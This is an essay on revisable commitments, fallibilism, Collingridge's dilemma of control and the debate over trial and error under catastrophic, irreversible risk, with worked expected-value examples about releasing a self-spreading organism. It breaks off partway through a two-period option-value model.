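# Revisable commitments and error-correction in decisions under catastrophic risk

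## Revisable commitments, fallibilism and mistakes that cannot be undone

A revisable commitment is a plan or view that someone keeps to until a condition stated in advance is met. It falls between firm commitment and discretion, which are more familiar. A firm commitment is a plan that its holder has made impossible or very hard to change, whatever they learn later. Discretion means deciding afresh each time, with no rule fixed in advance. Philosophers, decision theorists and economists have written about which of these serves people best, often under other names. The choice is hardest when the person deciding may be wrong and some of the possible mistakes are catastrophic and final.

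A revisable commitment is a plan with an abandonment condition, an observable event or measurement, chosen beforehand, at which the person gives the plan up. For example, the owner of an old car may resolve to keep it until a single repair bill comes to more than 800 euros. If she instead signs a three-year lease on a new car, with a ruinous penalty for early return, she has made a firm commitment, and the lease continues even if she loses her job in the second month. If she decides nothing beforehand and thinks the matter over at each breakdown, she is using discretion. She may have an open mind, but she has not made a revisable commitment, because she has not said what would make her change course.

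### Fallibilism in Peirce and Popper

The usual reason for leaving room to change course is fallibilism, the view that any belief, however well supported, may turn out to be wrong. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave the view its name. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* he derives it from the way people reason about facts, judging a whole collection by a sample. The unexamined part may be quite unlike the sample, so the conclusion is never certain. Because the sample is finite, a proportion estimated from it is never exact. The conclusion is also never strictly universal, because even a perfect ratio would leave room for the odd exception among endless cases, such as a calf with seven legs.

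Peirce then rejects the other supposed sources of certainty. Only reasoning could establish that a revelation is genuine, and reasoning is fallible. Claims that people took to be self-evident have often turned out to be false. Direct experience contains no claim, and it is already a memory by the time anyone examines it.

Peirce's fallibilism is more limited than scepticism. It concerns questions of fact, and he does not deny that people can usually count. But he thinks a very rich person should not stake his whole fortune against one cent that twice two is four, since he might be under hypnosis or briefly insane. Anyone who kept making such bets would lose one before too many millions of them. Peirce puts the longest odds worth giving on any truth of science at about a million million to one, which would cap the stake against a cent at ten billion dollars. The figure is a guess, but the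 example shows that how much doubt a person can safely ignore depends on how much she stands to lose. However, his argument relies on repeated bets, and someone who has staked everything and lost cannot bet again.

In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, Peirce argues that the small gap between very strong evidence and certainty matters when a theory that depends on certainty cannot accommodate awkward facts and people therefore discard them. This is his answer to an objection many people would raise, that plenty of things are certain enough for practical purposes.

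Peirce explains why mistakes will occur. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) drew a working method from much the same idea, which was to arrange things so that people find their mistakes. He is best known for holding that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. He held that in politics, too, people learn about the world only by trial and error.

### Beliefs, plans and the state of the world

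Someone who discovers a mistake may need to correct a belief, change a plan and repair physical damage, and some of these are much harder than others. Suppose a man believes that the two old oaks in his garden are dead. He fells one in March and books a contractor to fell the other in April. Then he sees living wood in the stump. He corrects his belief immediately, and he can cancel the second felling with a phone call and perhaps a cancellation fee. But he cannot restore the first oak, and he will not live to see a replacement reach its size, which would take a century.

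Fallibilism is a thesis about revising beliefs. A person can hold every belief tentatively and revise it as soon as the evidence changes, but still have destroyed something irreplaceable while acting on one of them.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher draws a related distinction in *The Ways of Error* (2009) between cognitive error (believing what is false) and practical error (acting against one's own aims). A person can always avoid false beliefs by suspending judgement, but she cannot always avoid practical error by declining to act, because sometimes she goes wrong either way. Rescher adds that people face such situations only because of an earlier mistake, like a man who has made two promises and cannot keep both. That seems too strong, because a doctor facing an unfamiliar infection may have done nothing wrong beforehand, and both treating and waiting may still turn out badly.

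Rescher also distinguishes the extent of an error, or how far it is from the truth, from its gravity, or how serious its consequences are. If a witness mistakenly places a suspect away from the scene of a crime, it makes no difference to the trial whether she puts him ten miles away or a thousand. A nearly correct belief about a dangerous technology could likewise do as much damage as a wildly wrong one.

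### Popper's case for small reforms

Popper's political thought is the best-known attempt to build a practice on fallibilism. He set it out in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he began both works in response to the rise of fascism in Austria and elsewhere, and the war that followed. His 1940 lecture *Ideal and Reality in Society* is a shorter statement of it. leontrolski's *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022) reprints the lecture for people who work in software.

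In the lecture, Popper contrasts two kinds of reformer. The Utopian social engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and then works towards it. The piecemeal social engineer may or may not have an ideal in mind, but he looks for the worst evils of the day and changes one institution at a time, such as insurance, the arbitration courts or the schools.

Popper thinks the second reformer has easier questions to answer. People can judge for themselves whether they are suffering, but hardly anyone can judge whether a plan for an entire society would work. If the reform of a single institution goes wrong, the damage is not very great and readjustment is not very difficult. The reformer also learns more from changing one institution, because he can see how it fits in with the others. In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted by Econlib, Popper describes this reformer going step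 by step and comparing the results he expected with those he got.

The Utopian reformer loses this feedback. Rebuilding a society causes many people hardship for a long time, so the people in charge have to ignore complaints. They suppress reasonable complaints along with unreasonable ones, and so lose their best means of finding out what has gone wrong. The work also takes so long that ideals change before anyone can finish it. The steps taken so far may lead away from a successor's ideal, in which case the sacrifices were for nothing.

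Popper answers the objection that small experiments teach little about large changes. He agrees that socialism in one village would tell us little about socialism in a country, but denies that this helps the Utopian. A new tax or a new kind of life insurance is also a small experiment, and it takes place within society under ordinary conditions. He adds that mechanical engineers can plan a whole factory on paper because they have already made all kinds of mistakes on models and older factories.

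The same concern with removing errors shapes Popper's account of democracy. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) explains that he wanted to replace the old question of who should rule with the question of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He defined a democracy as a government that the ruled can get rid of without bloodshed. Such a government may still make bad decisions, but the ruled can dismiss the people who made them.

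Cornelissen argues that the line between piecemeal and Utopian engineering is hard to maintain if reason covers only the choice of means, because somebody also has to choose the ends. His criticism bears on every scheme for correcting errors. For example, whether a tax that halves smoking and bankrupts tobacconists is a success or a mistake depends on its purpose. Popper's advice to fight evident suffering is a partial answer, since people agree more readily about that than about the ideal society. But where people disagree about what counts as harm, they cannot decide whether to reverse a policy just by comparing its expected and actual results.

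Popper's case assumes that a failed reform does limited damage and leaves someone able to readjust. If the first failure is ruinous and final, no one can apply its lesson to a second attempt. Keeping reforms small does not remove the problem, because a small act can have enormous effects if it releases something that can multiply.

### Catastrophe and irreversibility

Whether people call an event a catastrophe depends on more than the number of deaths. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson opens his survey *Catastrophic Risk* with the Kaprun train accident, which killed 155 people in Austria and led to two days of national mourning. Road accidents in Austria killed 552 people in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe. Stefánsson sets out several definitions of catastrophe that treat such cases differently.

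Martin Peterson gives the simplest definition of a catastrophe. He measures how desirable each outcome is for some person or group and sets a threshold; every outcome at or below it is a catastrophe for them. A small child's death is a catastrophe for the parents but usually not for the country. The Spanish flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, was a catastrophe for the world. The definition's weakness is that much depends on how one divides up outcomes. If 155 extra road deaths follow from a single decision to raise the speed limit, they may count as one outcome and cross the threshold, while the same number of deaths in unrelated accidents may not.

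Ralph Keeney's definition compares risks rather than outcomes. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with more deaths at a lower probability is more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Applying this definition requires exact probabilities, and Stefánsson points out that nobody has them for many of the risks people worry about most. Richard Posner's definition instead requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with everything that came before.

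Peterson's threshold is the best fit for decisions under catastrophic risk, provided one specifies who would suffer the catastrophe. It applies to a household, a state or a species, and does not require exact probabilities.

Existential catastrophes are at the far end of the scale. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) arrives at a definition of an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The expected value is the average over the ways the future might go, weighted by their probability. Greaves measures the fraction against the expected value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She suggests a cut-off of 90 per cent of that loss, but adds that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept is vague in the same way.

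Greaves also gives an example that separates a catastrophe from its discovery. A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI technology makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else keeps hoping to overthrow it until, years later, they learn the truth. Greaves's sense is that the catastrophe took place at the takeover and that the discovery is only evidence of it, though she admits a reader could disagree. As in the case of the felled oak, the facts were settled long before people's beliefs changed.

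An effect is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take so much money or time that doing so defeats the purpose. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A bad haircut grows out in months and a polluted lake may recover in decades, but an extinct species cannot be brought back with present means. Catastrophic effects are not always irreversible, nor are irreversible effects always catastrophic. A country may recover within ten years from a recession that was catastrophic for it, and demolishing a medieval chapel is irreversible but catastrophic for hardly anyone. The hard decisions are those that threaten both at once, and often nobody can be sure beforehand that they do. Greaves remarks that even a takeover that looks permanent has some chance of turning out to be short-lived.

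### Acting on a judgement that may be wrong

Fallibilism applies to judgements of danger as much as to judgements of safety, so knowing that we are fallible is not enough reason to avoid everything that might be catastrophic. A regulator who withholds a good vaccine for fear of side effects it does not have makes a mistake, and people die as a result. Rescher describes a trade-off between errors of commission (accepting falsehoods, doing harm) and errors of omission (missing truths, failing to do what the situation requires). Past a certain point, any workable policy that reduces one kind of error increases the other, and he insists that omissions can be just as serious. Choosing between acting and holding back therefore requires considering how likely each mistake is and how bad its consequences would be.

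Some philosophers take the doubt much further. An act has endless consequences, nearly all of them unknown, so they argue that perhaps nobody has grounds for thinking any act better overall than any other, a problem they call cluelessness. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell (2026) disputes Anthony DiGiovanni's version of this argument. DiGiovanni holds that to prefer one act for its total consequences, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add them all up, would rate it higher. On this view, everyone's grasp of the consequences is too coarse to provide such a reason, not least because many possible consequences have not occurred to anybody, so no such preference is justified.

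Chappell replies that this confuses difficulty with hopelessness. He often has no idea which of two policies is better, but further inquiry might change that. A philosopher who says we are clueless has to make the much bolder claim that no realistic amount of inquiry would ever help. DiGiovanni objects that any exact probability would be arbitrary, and Chappell answers that some probability may still be the best supported one even if nobody can state a procedure for finding it. He is also more confident that starting a nuclear war would be a bad bet for the world than that all the premises of the argument for cluelessness are true. He recommends using our best judgment rather than suspending it.

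A commenter under the essay asks Chappell to imagine an Anti-Richard, who looks at the same considerations and judges that a nuclear war would be good on balance, and asks why we should trust either of them more than a coin flip. Chappell answers that no neutral procedure will settle the question, just as none settles whether the past is a guide to the future, so we have to judge which of the claims themselves are more credible. That seems right as far as it goes, because if the lack of a neutral proof ruled out acting on a judgement, it would also rule out believing nearly anything.

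Each judgement is only as good as the considerations behind it, however, and one that Chappell offers needs care when catastrophe is possible. He proposes that acts which look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. He calls this a default with many exceptions, and an act that brings visible benefits at first and irreversible harm later would be one of them. A person may still act on an estimate such as "ninety per cent safe" while knowing that the estimate could be mistaken.

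### The release example

In a hypothetical case, a government is deciding whether to release an engineered organism that spreads by itself and suppresses a disease-carrying insect. Its advisers judge that the organism has a 0.9 probability of being harmless, in which case releasing it would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. They give a 0.1 probability that it is dangerous, in which case release would bring the same 10 units in the first period but a loss of 150 in the second. Nobody can recall the organism after its release.

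| The organism is | Probability | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| dangerous | 0.1 | 10 | −150 | −140 |

The expected value of releasing now is the average of the two totals, each weighted by its probability:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 140 = 18 − 14 = 4.

Never releasing is worth 0, because the units measure gains and losses against leaving things as they are. On these figures, a government choosing today between releasing and never releasing would release if it went by the average alone.

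The calculation values a unit in the second period the same as a unit in the first, and it gives catastrophe no special weight. If the government defines a catastrophe as any total loss above 100 units, the dangerous case qualifies. Under Keeney's comparison, applied to units of loss instead of deaths, a one-in-ten chance of losing 140 units is more catastrophic than a certain loss of 14. Both reduce expected value by 14, so a government that maximises expected value is indifferent between them.

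The margin is also small. If *p* is the probability that the organism is dangerous, the expected value of releasing it is 20 − 160*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.125. If the advisers had said 0.05 instead of 0.1, releasing it would be worth 12; if they had said 0.15, it would be worth −4. The government knows that its advisers are fallible, but this alone gives it no reason to think they have understated the danger rather than overstated it. If they have overstated it, never releasing the organism lets people fall ill unnecessarily.

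The first period of a release would not correct a mistaken belief about the organism either, because it brings the same 10 units whether the organism is harmless or dangerous.

The government has the same options as the car owner. It could make a firm commitment by banning the release in a treaty that would be ruinous to leave. It could leave the decision to each new minister's discretion. Or it could make a revisable commitment to hold off until a named trial gives a named result. The release itself works like a firm commitment, even if nobody intends it as one. A minister who learns in the second period that the organism is dangerous can cancel further releases, but the organism will go on spreading.

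## Could a mistake be noticed and undone in time?

Nobody can undo the release of the organism, but many decisions leave some time to correct a mistake. Whether there is enough depends on how quickly people would notice the error, agree on a response and carry out the remedy, and on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. A decision is correctable only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to remedy < time until the harm is irreversible.

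Both sides of the comparison start at the moment of the act, so time is already running out while everything still looks fine.

### Cod and crayfish

Suppose a fisheries authority raises the catch limit for cod too high. Its annual survey would reveal the falling stock within 12 months. Its council would need another 4 months to agree on a lower limit, and the boats would need 2 months to comply, so the authority would correct its mistake in 18 months. Biologists think the stock could withstand 60 months of overfishing before it became too small to recover. Even if the authority misread three surveys in a row, which would add 36 months, it would have 6 months to spare.

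Now suppose the authority also lets a company farm a foreign crayfish in ponds beside a river, and some escape in the first week. Nobody would find one in the river for 24 months, the council would take another 6 months to order a cull, and trapping would take 12 more. But 18 months after the escape, the crayfish would already have spread too far for trapping to remove them.

| Months | Higher cod catch | Crayfish farm |
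|---|---|---|
| to notice | 12 | 24 |
| to decide | 4 | 6 |
| to remedy | 2 | 12 |
| total response | 18 | 42 |
| until irreversible | 60 | 18 |

To undo the second decision in time, the authority would have to look for crayfish more often. A faster council would not be enough, because by the time anyone notices the crayfish it is six months too late. If the authority inspected the river every 3 months and let one official order trapping within a month, the whole response would take 16 months, which is just within the limit.

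All these figures are estimates, and the time until the harm is irreversible is often the hardest to estimate because people may discover the point of no return only by passing it. The authority should therefore trust the 2-month margin for the crayfish much less than the 42-month margin for the cod. A mistake can still do harm when the decision passes the test, since fishing families may lose income while the authority corrects it. If no remedy exists, as with the organism, the time to remedy is infinite, and the decision fails the test even if people notice the mistake immediately.

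Asteroid defence involves the same steps, although the danger does not come from anyone's decision. In *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, a speaker named Daly reduced the problem to finding the asteroids, developing ways to prevent or soften an impact, and deciding how to act under massive uncertainty. Daly said astronomers had reached the limits of what they could do from the ground and, at the current rate, would need decades to find every asteroid large enough to devastate a region.

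### Collingridge's dilemma of control

People often can't notice and undo a mistake with a new technology in time. The British scholar David Collingridge offered an explanation, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people could still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once those effects are plain, changing it has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a reason for the early ignorance. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only after people have turned it into products, used it on a large scale and built other activities around it.

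The remedy is therefore quick at the start, when nobody has noticed an error, and slow by the time somebody has.

Collingridge put little faith in better prediction. He followed Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and he rejected what he called the justificationist view, that a decision is rational only if the person making it can fully justify it. Nobody can do that under ignorance, when people cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. He advised preferring decisions that would be cheap and easy to change if they turned out to be wrong, and he described several properties that make them so.

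A decision is corrigible if people can easily correct its particular errors. A city can remove a painted bus lane within a week if it causes traffic jams, but it cannot fix a tram tunnel dug in the wrong place that quickly.

Controllability is broader than corrigibility. It is how effectively, cheaply and quickly the public can change the direction in which a technology is developing. A regulator may find it easy to make a carmaker replace faulty brakes, so the brakes are corrigible. But transport as a whole is not very controllable if the same regulator has almost no power to reduce the country's dependence on cars.

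Control cost is the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. When people cannot estimate it in advance, Collingridge recommends options with low fixed costs, because they lose less money if the decision is wrong. For example, a council that sends its waste to a neighbouring town's plant can end the contract at three months' notice. If it instead borrows 50 million euros to build an incinerator and then finds that the fumes are harmful, it still owes the 50 million after closing the plant.

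Flexibility comes from keeping several options open and not depending on any one technology. Collingridge favoured systems of many small units over a few large ones. An island with twenty small generators can replace a bad design a few machines at a time, while an island with one big power station must keep running it until a replacement is ready. But the small generators may produce more expensive electricity, because the island gives up economies of scale.

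A decision is insensitive to error if people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and the mistake makes little difference to the final result. A farmer who sows the poorer of two similar kinds of wheat might lose three per cent of one harvest, and can sow the other kind next year. An air traffic controller can correct a wrong instruction within seconds, but hundreds of people may die if she fails to do so. Her decision is therefore corrigible but not insensitive to error.

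### Entrenchment, the hedging circle and Kehoe

A technology is entrenched when so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge found this especially in projects with large units, long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, the US space shuttle, high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, and large irrigation schemes in developing countries. Such projects may be economical when they work, but their size makes mistakes slow and expensive to correct. Competition can increase entrenchment, because rival firms or countries race to improve the same technology and stop exploring alternatives.

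In the cases so far, people eventually see the mistake. Collingridge also described a process, the hedging circle, in which the response to uncertainty removes the evidence of error. Suppose planners at an electricity company expect demand to reach 100 units in ten years. They build for 120 because they fear blackouts more than idle power stations. The company has 20 units to spare, so it cuts its prices, and households install electric heating. Demand reaches 118. The planners conclude that they were right to build the extra capacity, and they add a similar margin next time.

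If the planners had built for 100 and paid for insulation, demand might have stayed near 100, but nobody will ever find out. Collingridge thought the circle began because the planners counted only the cost of failing to meet demand, which made expanding the existing system look safer than investing in efficiency or small generators. The mistake may never be noticed, because each new observation seems to confirm the forecast.

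An error can also stay hidden when the people who might find it all rely on the same expert. Collingridge's example is Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. His findings came to determine the threshold for safe exposure to lead, and that threshold was wrong. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's "Kehoe problem" as the tendency of a few experts to dominate a field of research. If ten official reports all depend on one man's findings, their agreement adds no evidence.

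A mistaken safety limit can also discourage the search for evidence against it. If doctors assume that nobody below the limit has lead poisoning, they are likely to attribute the symptoms to something else, and the cases that would show the limit is wrong go unrecorded. Collingridge named two further obstacles to discovering bias among experts. Some interests can pay for far more expertise than others, and official secrecy protects important claims from criticism. He wanted institutions that expect experts to disagree, and he saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a particular policy. Genus and Stirling add that such advocacy is acceptable only if the scientists keep to scientific standards and reasoned debate.

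### Where Collingridge's account falls short

Genus and Stirling are sympathetic to Collingridge and complain that many writers cite his dilemma but ignore the rest of his work. They also find gaps in that work. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but he did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they could influence a decision against much more powerful interests. He also hoped that experts who disagree might reach agreement by appealing to background values they share, but people may dispute those values too.

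Other critics accused him of treating technology and society as separate things, one controlling the other. Collingridge replied that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling still think that the word "control" sounds mechanical, and that he paid too little attention to the wider institutions in which people make these decisions.

Genus and Stirling's most important criticism of Collingridge for catastrophic risk concerns his preference for small steps. Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions that they cannot take incrementally, but a problem such as climate change seems to require large changes quickly. Genus and Stirling answer that many small steps can add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains. The time test shows why. If the harm from doing too little becomes irreversible in twenty years and the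 small steps take forty, caution about each step leads to an irreversible mistake overall.

Collingridge's later work raises a similar difficulty. In 1992 he wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, each with a veto. A veto may prevent a disaster by blocking a project before it starts, but vetoes over stopping a project make that decision take longer, perhaps longer than the time available.

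Genus and Stirling recommend judging a new technology by qualities that people can observe now, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility, and relying less on forecasts of its consequences. This is sound advice for something like a painted bus lane, which is clearly easy to remove. But reversibility depends partly on future conditions, so the claim that a technology could always be recalled is also a forecast and may be wrong.

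### The dispute over trial and error

Collingridge wanted people to make mistakes that they could learn from. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that existential risks allow no such mistakes. He observes that people learned to deal with wild animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because these disasters happened many times and left survivors. Humanity cannot wait for an existential catastrophe, limit the damage and do better next time. It has to foresee new threats, act to prevent them, and accept the moral and economic costs of doing so.

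People can often test parts of a defence before they need it. A space agency can practise changing the path of a harmless asteroid, and a health service can rehearse its pandemic response during an ordinary influenza season. But they cannot observe how the whole defence performs in a catastrophe that would end everything, and then repair it.

Prevention can go wrong as well. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) grants that few institutions are capable of getting precautions right the first time. Governments could use speculative dangers as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, and such attempts at prevention could increase existential risk overall. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes a related worry. Many people value political liberty partly because it promotes technological progress, so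 the case for liberty weakens if that progress threatens catastrophe.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error long before Bostrom wrote. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, responded to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a nuclear reactor overheated and released radioactive gases. Some people took the accident as proof that nobody should run such risks. Wildavsky thought they were demanding trials with a guarantee against error, a standard the steam engine would never have met. First models are rarely reliable, but people have to build them to find the faults and make later models safer.

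The old dangers also continue in the meantime. In one of his examples, recounted on the website Contemporary Thinkers, a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, and manufacturers may replace it with one they know much less about. And if the government orders everyone to follow the safest known practice, nobody can discover a safer one.

Wildavsky distinguishes anticipation, which means preventing a harm before it happens, from resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. According to his Econlib article on risk with Adam Wildavsky, anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedies work, which people often cannot know. Resilience requires less foresight but plenty of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and good organisation, which people can apply to problems that nobody predicted.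 In his letter, he adds that trying to prevent every conceivable harm is so expensive that only large organisations can afford it. Such organisations tend to respond to danger in a uniform way, so surprises become rarer but more likely to be catastrophic.

Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety*, describes Wildavsky's view of how a society learns. Very large numbers of people take small risks, some of them fail, and the rest find out where the hazards are. This works when a failure harms only those who made the attempt, or at least leaves most people able to learn from it. An organism that spreads across a continent does not meet this condition, because its release is a single trial that involves everybody.

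In the release example, people may also learn nothing in time, because the first period goes equally well whether or not the organism is dangerous. The government would be accepting the risk of error without gaining the knowledge that is supposed to justify it.

In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leave the rest to resilience. He would also have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because he did not want a country to depend on a single source. According to the publisher's summary of his *Searching for Safety*, he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore narrower than it looks, since both would try to prevent some harms in advance. They would probably disagree about how many, and about how well anyone can identify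 them.

A bolder reply is that the exceptional cases do not exist. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller claims that people lack the power to build a weapon that could annihilate all of humanity, but can recover from the errors that science and technology normally bring. If he were right, trial and error would always remain possible. But past recoveries are poor evidence for his claim, because they involved earlier technologies and because no one would be alive to observe a failure to recover.

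### Deutsch and the growth of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general defence of learning in *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He holds that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge, because people can do anything the laws of physics permit once they know how. For instance, no law of physics forbids turning a sick body into a healthy one, so a cure is possible. He adds that the most important knowledge in a civilisation's institutions is how to detect and eliminate errors.

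He distinguishes this from recklessness. He uses "blind optimism" for proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes would not happen, and "blind pessimism" for avoiding everything not known to be safe. He identifies blind pessimism with the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting cautiously when the evidence of harm is uncertain.

Deutsch illustrates his optimism with a story about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that year the king may die, the prisoner may escape, or he may learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. He cannot yet list the ideas he will have, so he should not plan as if he will have none. The story is persuasive, but it depends on the prisoner having a year, and his ingenuity would probably not save him if the execution were at dawn.

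Deutsch includes this limit in the theory. He writes that people fail because they did not know enough "in time", and allows that physics may forbid removing an evil within a given time and with given resources. In Harris's *Finding Our Way*, Deutsch says there is no guarantee that civilisation or our species will survive, only that we know in principle how they can. Someone deciding about the crayfish farm needs to know whether people will learn how to remove crayfish within 18 months, which does not follow from a method being physically possible.

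The argument does give people a reason to build up knowledge and wealth before they know what they will need them for, since this could shorten the time to remedy for many different dangers. Deutsch's view of climate change fits this argument. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told Horgan that geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) should come first, easing the effects on people second, and cutting emissions third. But geoengineering would also have to pass the time test, and a mistake in it could affect the whole world.

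In the Nautilus essay *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), Deutsch advises making harmful mistakes in theory or in the laboratory whenever possible. He admits that this is not always possible, since a surgeon with a dying patient cannot confine herself to theory. Still, it is the best suggestion in this dispute for combining learning with safety. How much it achieves depends on how closely the laboratory failure resembles the real one.

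### Small failures and near misses

Bostrom mentions meteor impacts as a case in which smaller events closely resemble the catastrophe. A meteor large enough to wipe out a species is very rare, but smaller ones hit the Earth more often and help scientists estimate the probability of a large impact. Small and large impacts have the same cause and differ mainly in size. He thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

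A laboratory accident that he describes in the same paper is a more awkward case. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice instead produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. This was the kind of laboratory mistake Deutsch recommends, and it revealed a danger before anyone had died of it. But it did not show how likely a human epidemic was. The researchers also published the work openly, which Bostrom considers a hazard because a report that warns careful people may also show malicious ones what to do.

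Near misses provide only limited evidence about the probability of disaster. Suppose that a chemical plant has three safeguards, and that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. On fifty occasions two have failed and the last has held. This record gives the manager reason to be reassured that the last safeguard held each time, and also to be alarmed that the plant came so close to disaster so often. If the last safeguard had a 6 per cent chance of failing each time, the chance of fifty successes in a row would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5 per cent, so the record is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. But a rate of 2 per cent would produce the same record more than a third of the time, and at that rate one in every fifty such incidents would, on average, end in disaster.

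Even this estimate assumes that the next incident will be like the earlier ones. Although the engineers would have learned a lot about worn valves from the fifty incidents, they would not have learned about the risk of a flood that disables all three safeguards together, because such a flood would not produce any near misses beforehand.

The historical record may also make crises that threatened human survival look safer than they were, an effect that Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions under the name "anthropic shadow". People can look back only if humanity has survived, so every crisis in their history ended in survival, however likely extinction was.

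Small failures are most useful when the large failure would have the same cause, when people know how the damage grows with size, and when people report the small failures honestly. A plant that punishes workers for reporting leaks will soon have few leaks on record, even if many occur. Without these conditions, a small failure can still show that a danger exists, but a lack of small failures is weak evidence of safety.

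### A recall in the release example

Suppose now that the government develops a way of recalling the organism after the first period. If the organism is dangerous, the recall succeeds with probability *r*, and a recalled organism does no harm. It brings no further benefit either, so its second period is worth 0 instead of −150. The first period is still worth 10. The expected value of releasing a dangerous organism is therefore

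10 − 150 × (1 − *r*) = −140 + 150*r*.

The government leaves a harmless organism alone, and its release is worth 20 as before. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−140 + 150*r*) = 18 − 14 + 15*r* = 4 + 15*r*.

Releasing is worth 4 if there is no chance of a recall, as calculated earlier, 11.5 if there is an even chance, and 19 if a recall is certain. A certain recall adds 15 because it prevents a loss of 150 that would otherwise occur with probability 0.1.

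The recall succeeds only if the government notices the danger, decides to act and removes every organism that matters, all before the second period. Suppose the probability of noticing is 0.5, the probability of deciding in time after noticing is 0.8, and the probability that the removal then works is 0.9. The probability that the recall succeeds, *r*, is the product of these, 0.36, and releasing is worth 9.4. An engineer who reports that the recall "works nine times in ten" is describing only the removal. Even if removal always worked, the government would need some other sign of danger to know when to use it, because it can't detect the danger from the first-period benefits.

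The formula also omits the losses from recall attempts and false alarms. If each attempt to recall a dangerous organism uses up 20 units, the expected value falls by 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the government mistakenly recalls one harmless organism in ten, it loses 10 units of benefit each time, which lowers the expected value by another 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. The calculation still compares release only with never releasing, so it leaves out what the government might gain by waiting.

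The average also doesn't show how much risk of catastrophe remains. With *r* = 0.9, releasing is worth 17.5 on average, but there is still a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 140 units, which exceeds the government's threshold for catastrophe. The recall makes that loss ten times less likely but doesn't reduce its size.

The government also has to estimate *r*, the probability of recalling the organism if it is dangerous, and its estimate could easily be too high. Practice with a harmless relative may give a figure well above the true one, since whatever makes an organism dangerous, such as rapid spread, may also make it hard to catch. An overestimate matters more when the government relies more on the recall. If *p* is again the probability that the organism is dangerous, the expected value of releasing it is 20 − *p*(160 − 150*r*). A government that goes by expected value and believes that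 *r* is 0.9 will release the organism at any *p* below 0.8, instead of the earlier limit of 0.125. If *r* is actually 0.5, the expected value of a release at a *p* just under 0.8 is about −48.

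## What is it worth to wait and learn?

A recall corrects a mistake after the release. The government could instead hold the organism back for the first period, test it, and release it in the second if the test goes well. It would give up the first period's benefits, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the government might learn and what it would then do differently.

Economists worked out the value of such a delay in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both concluded that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible changes too readily.

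### The two-period model

Michael Hanemann later put the argument into clearer notation, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989) also use in *Option Value*. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of wild land. For the first period, d₁ = 1 if he develops it and d₁ = 0 if he leaves it wild, and d₂ is defined the same way for the second. Development can't be undone, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second.

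The planner knows the first-period benefit, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefit, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on whether the land is developed by then and on θ, which stands for whatever he does not yet know, such as whether a plant that grows there has a medical use. The benefits include those of leaving the land wild.

Suppose first that the planner will learn nothing about θ before the second period. The value of his first decision is then

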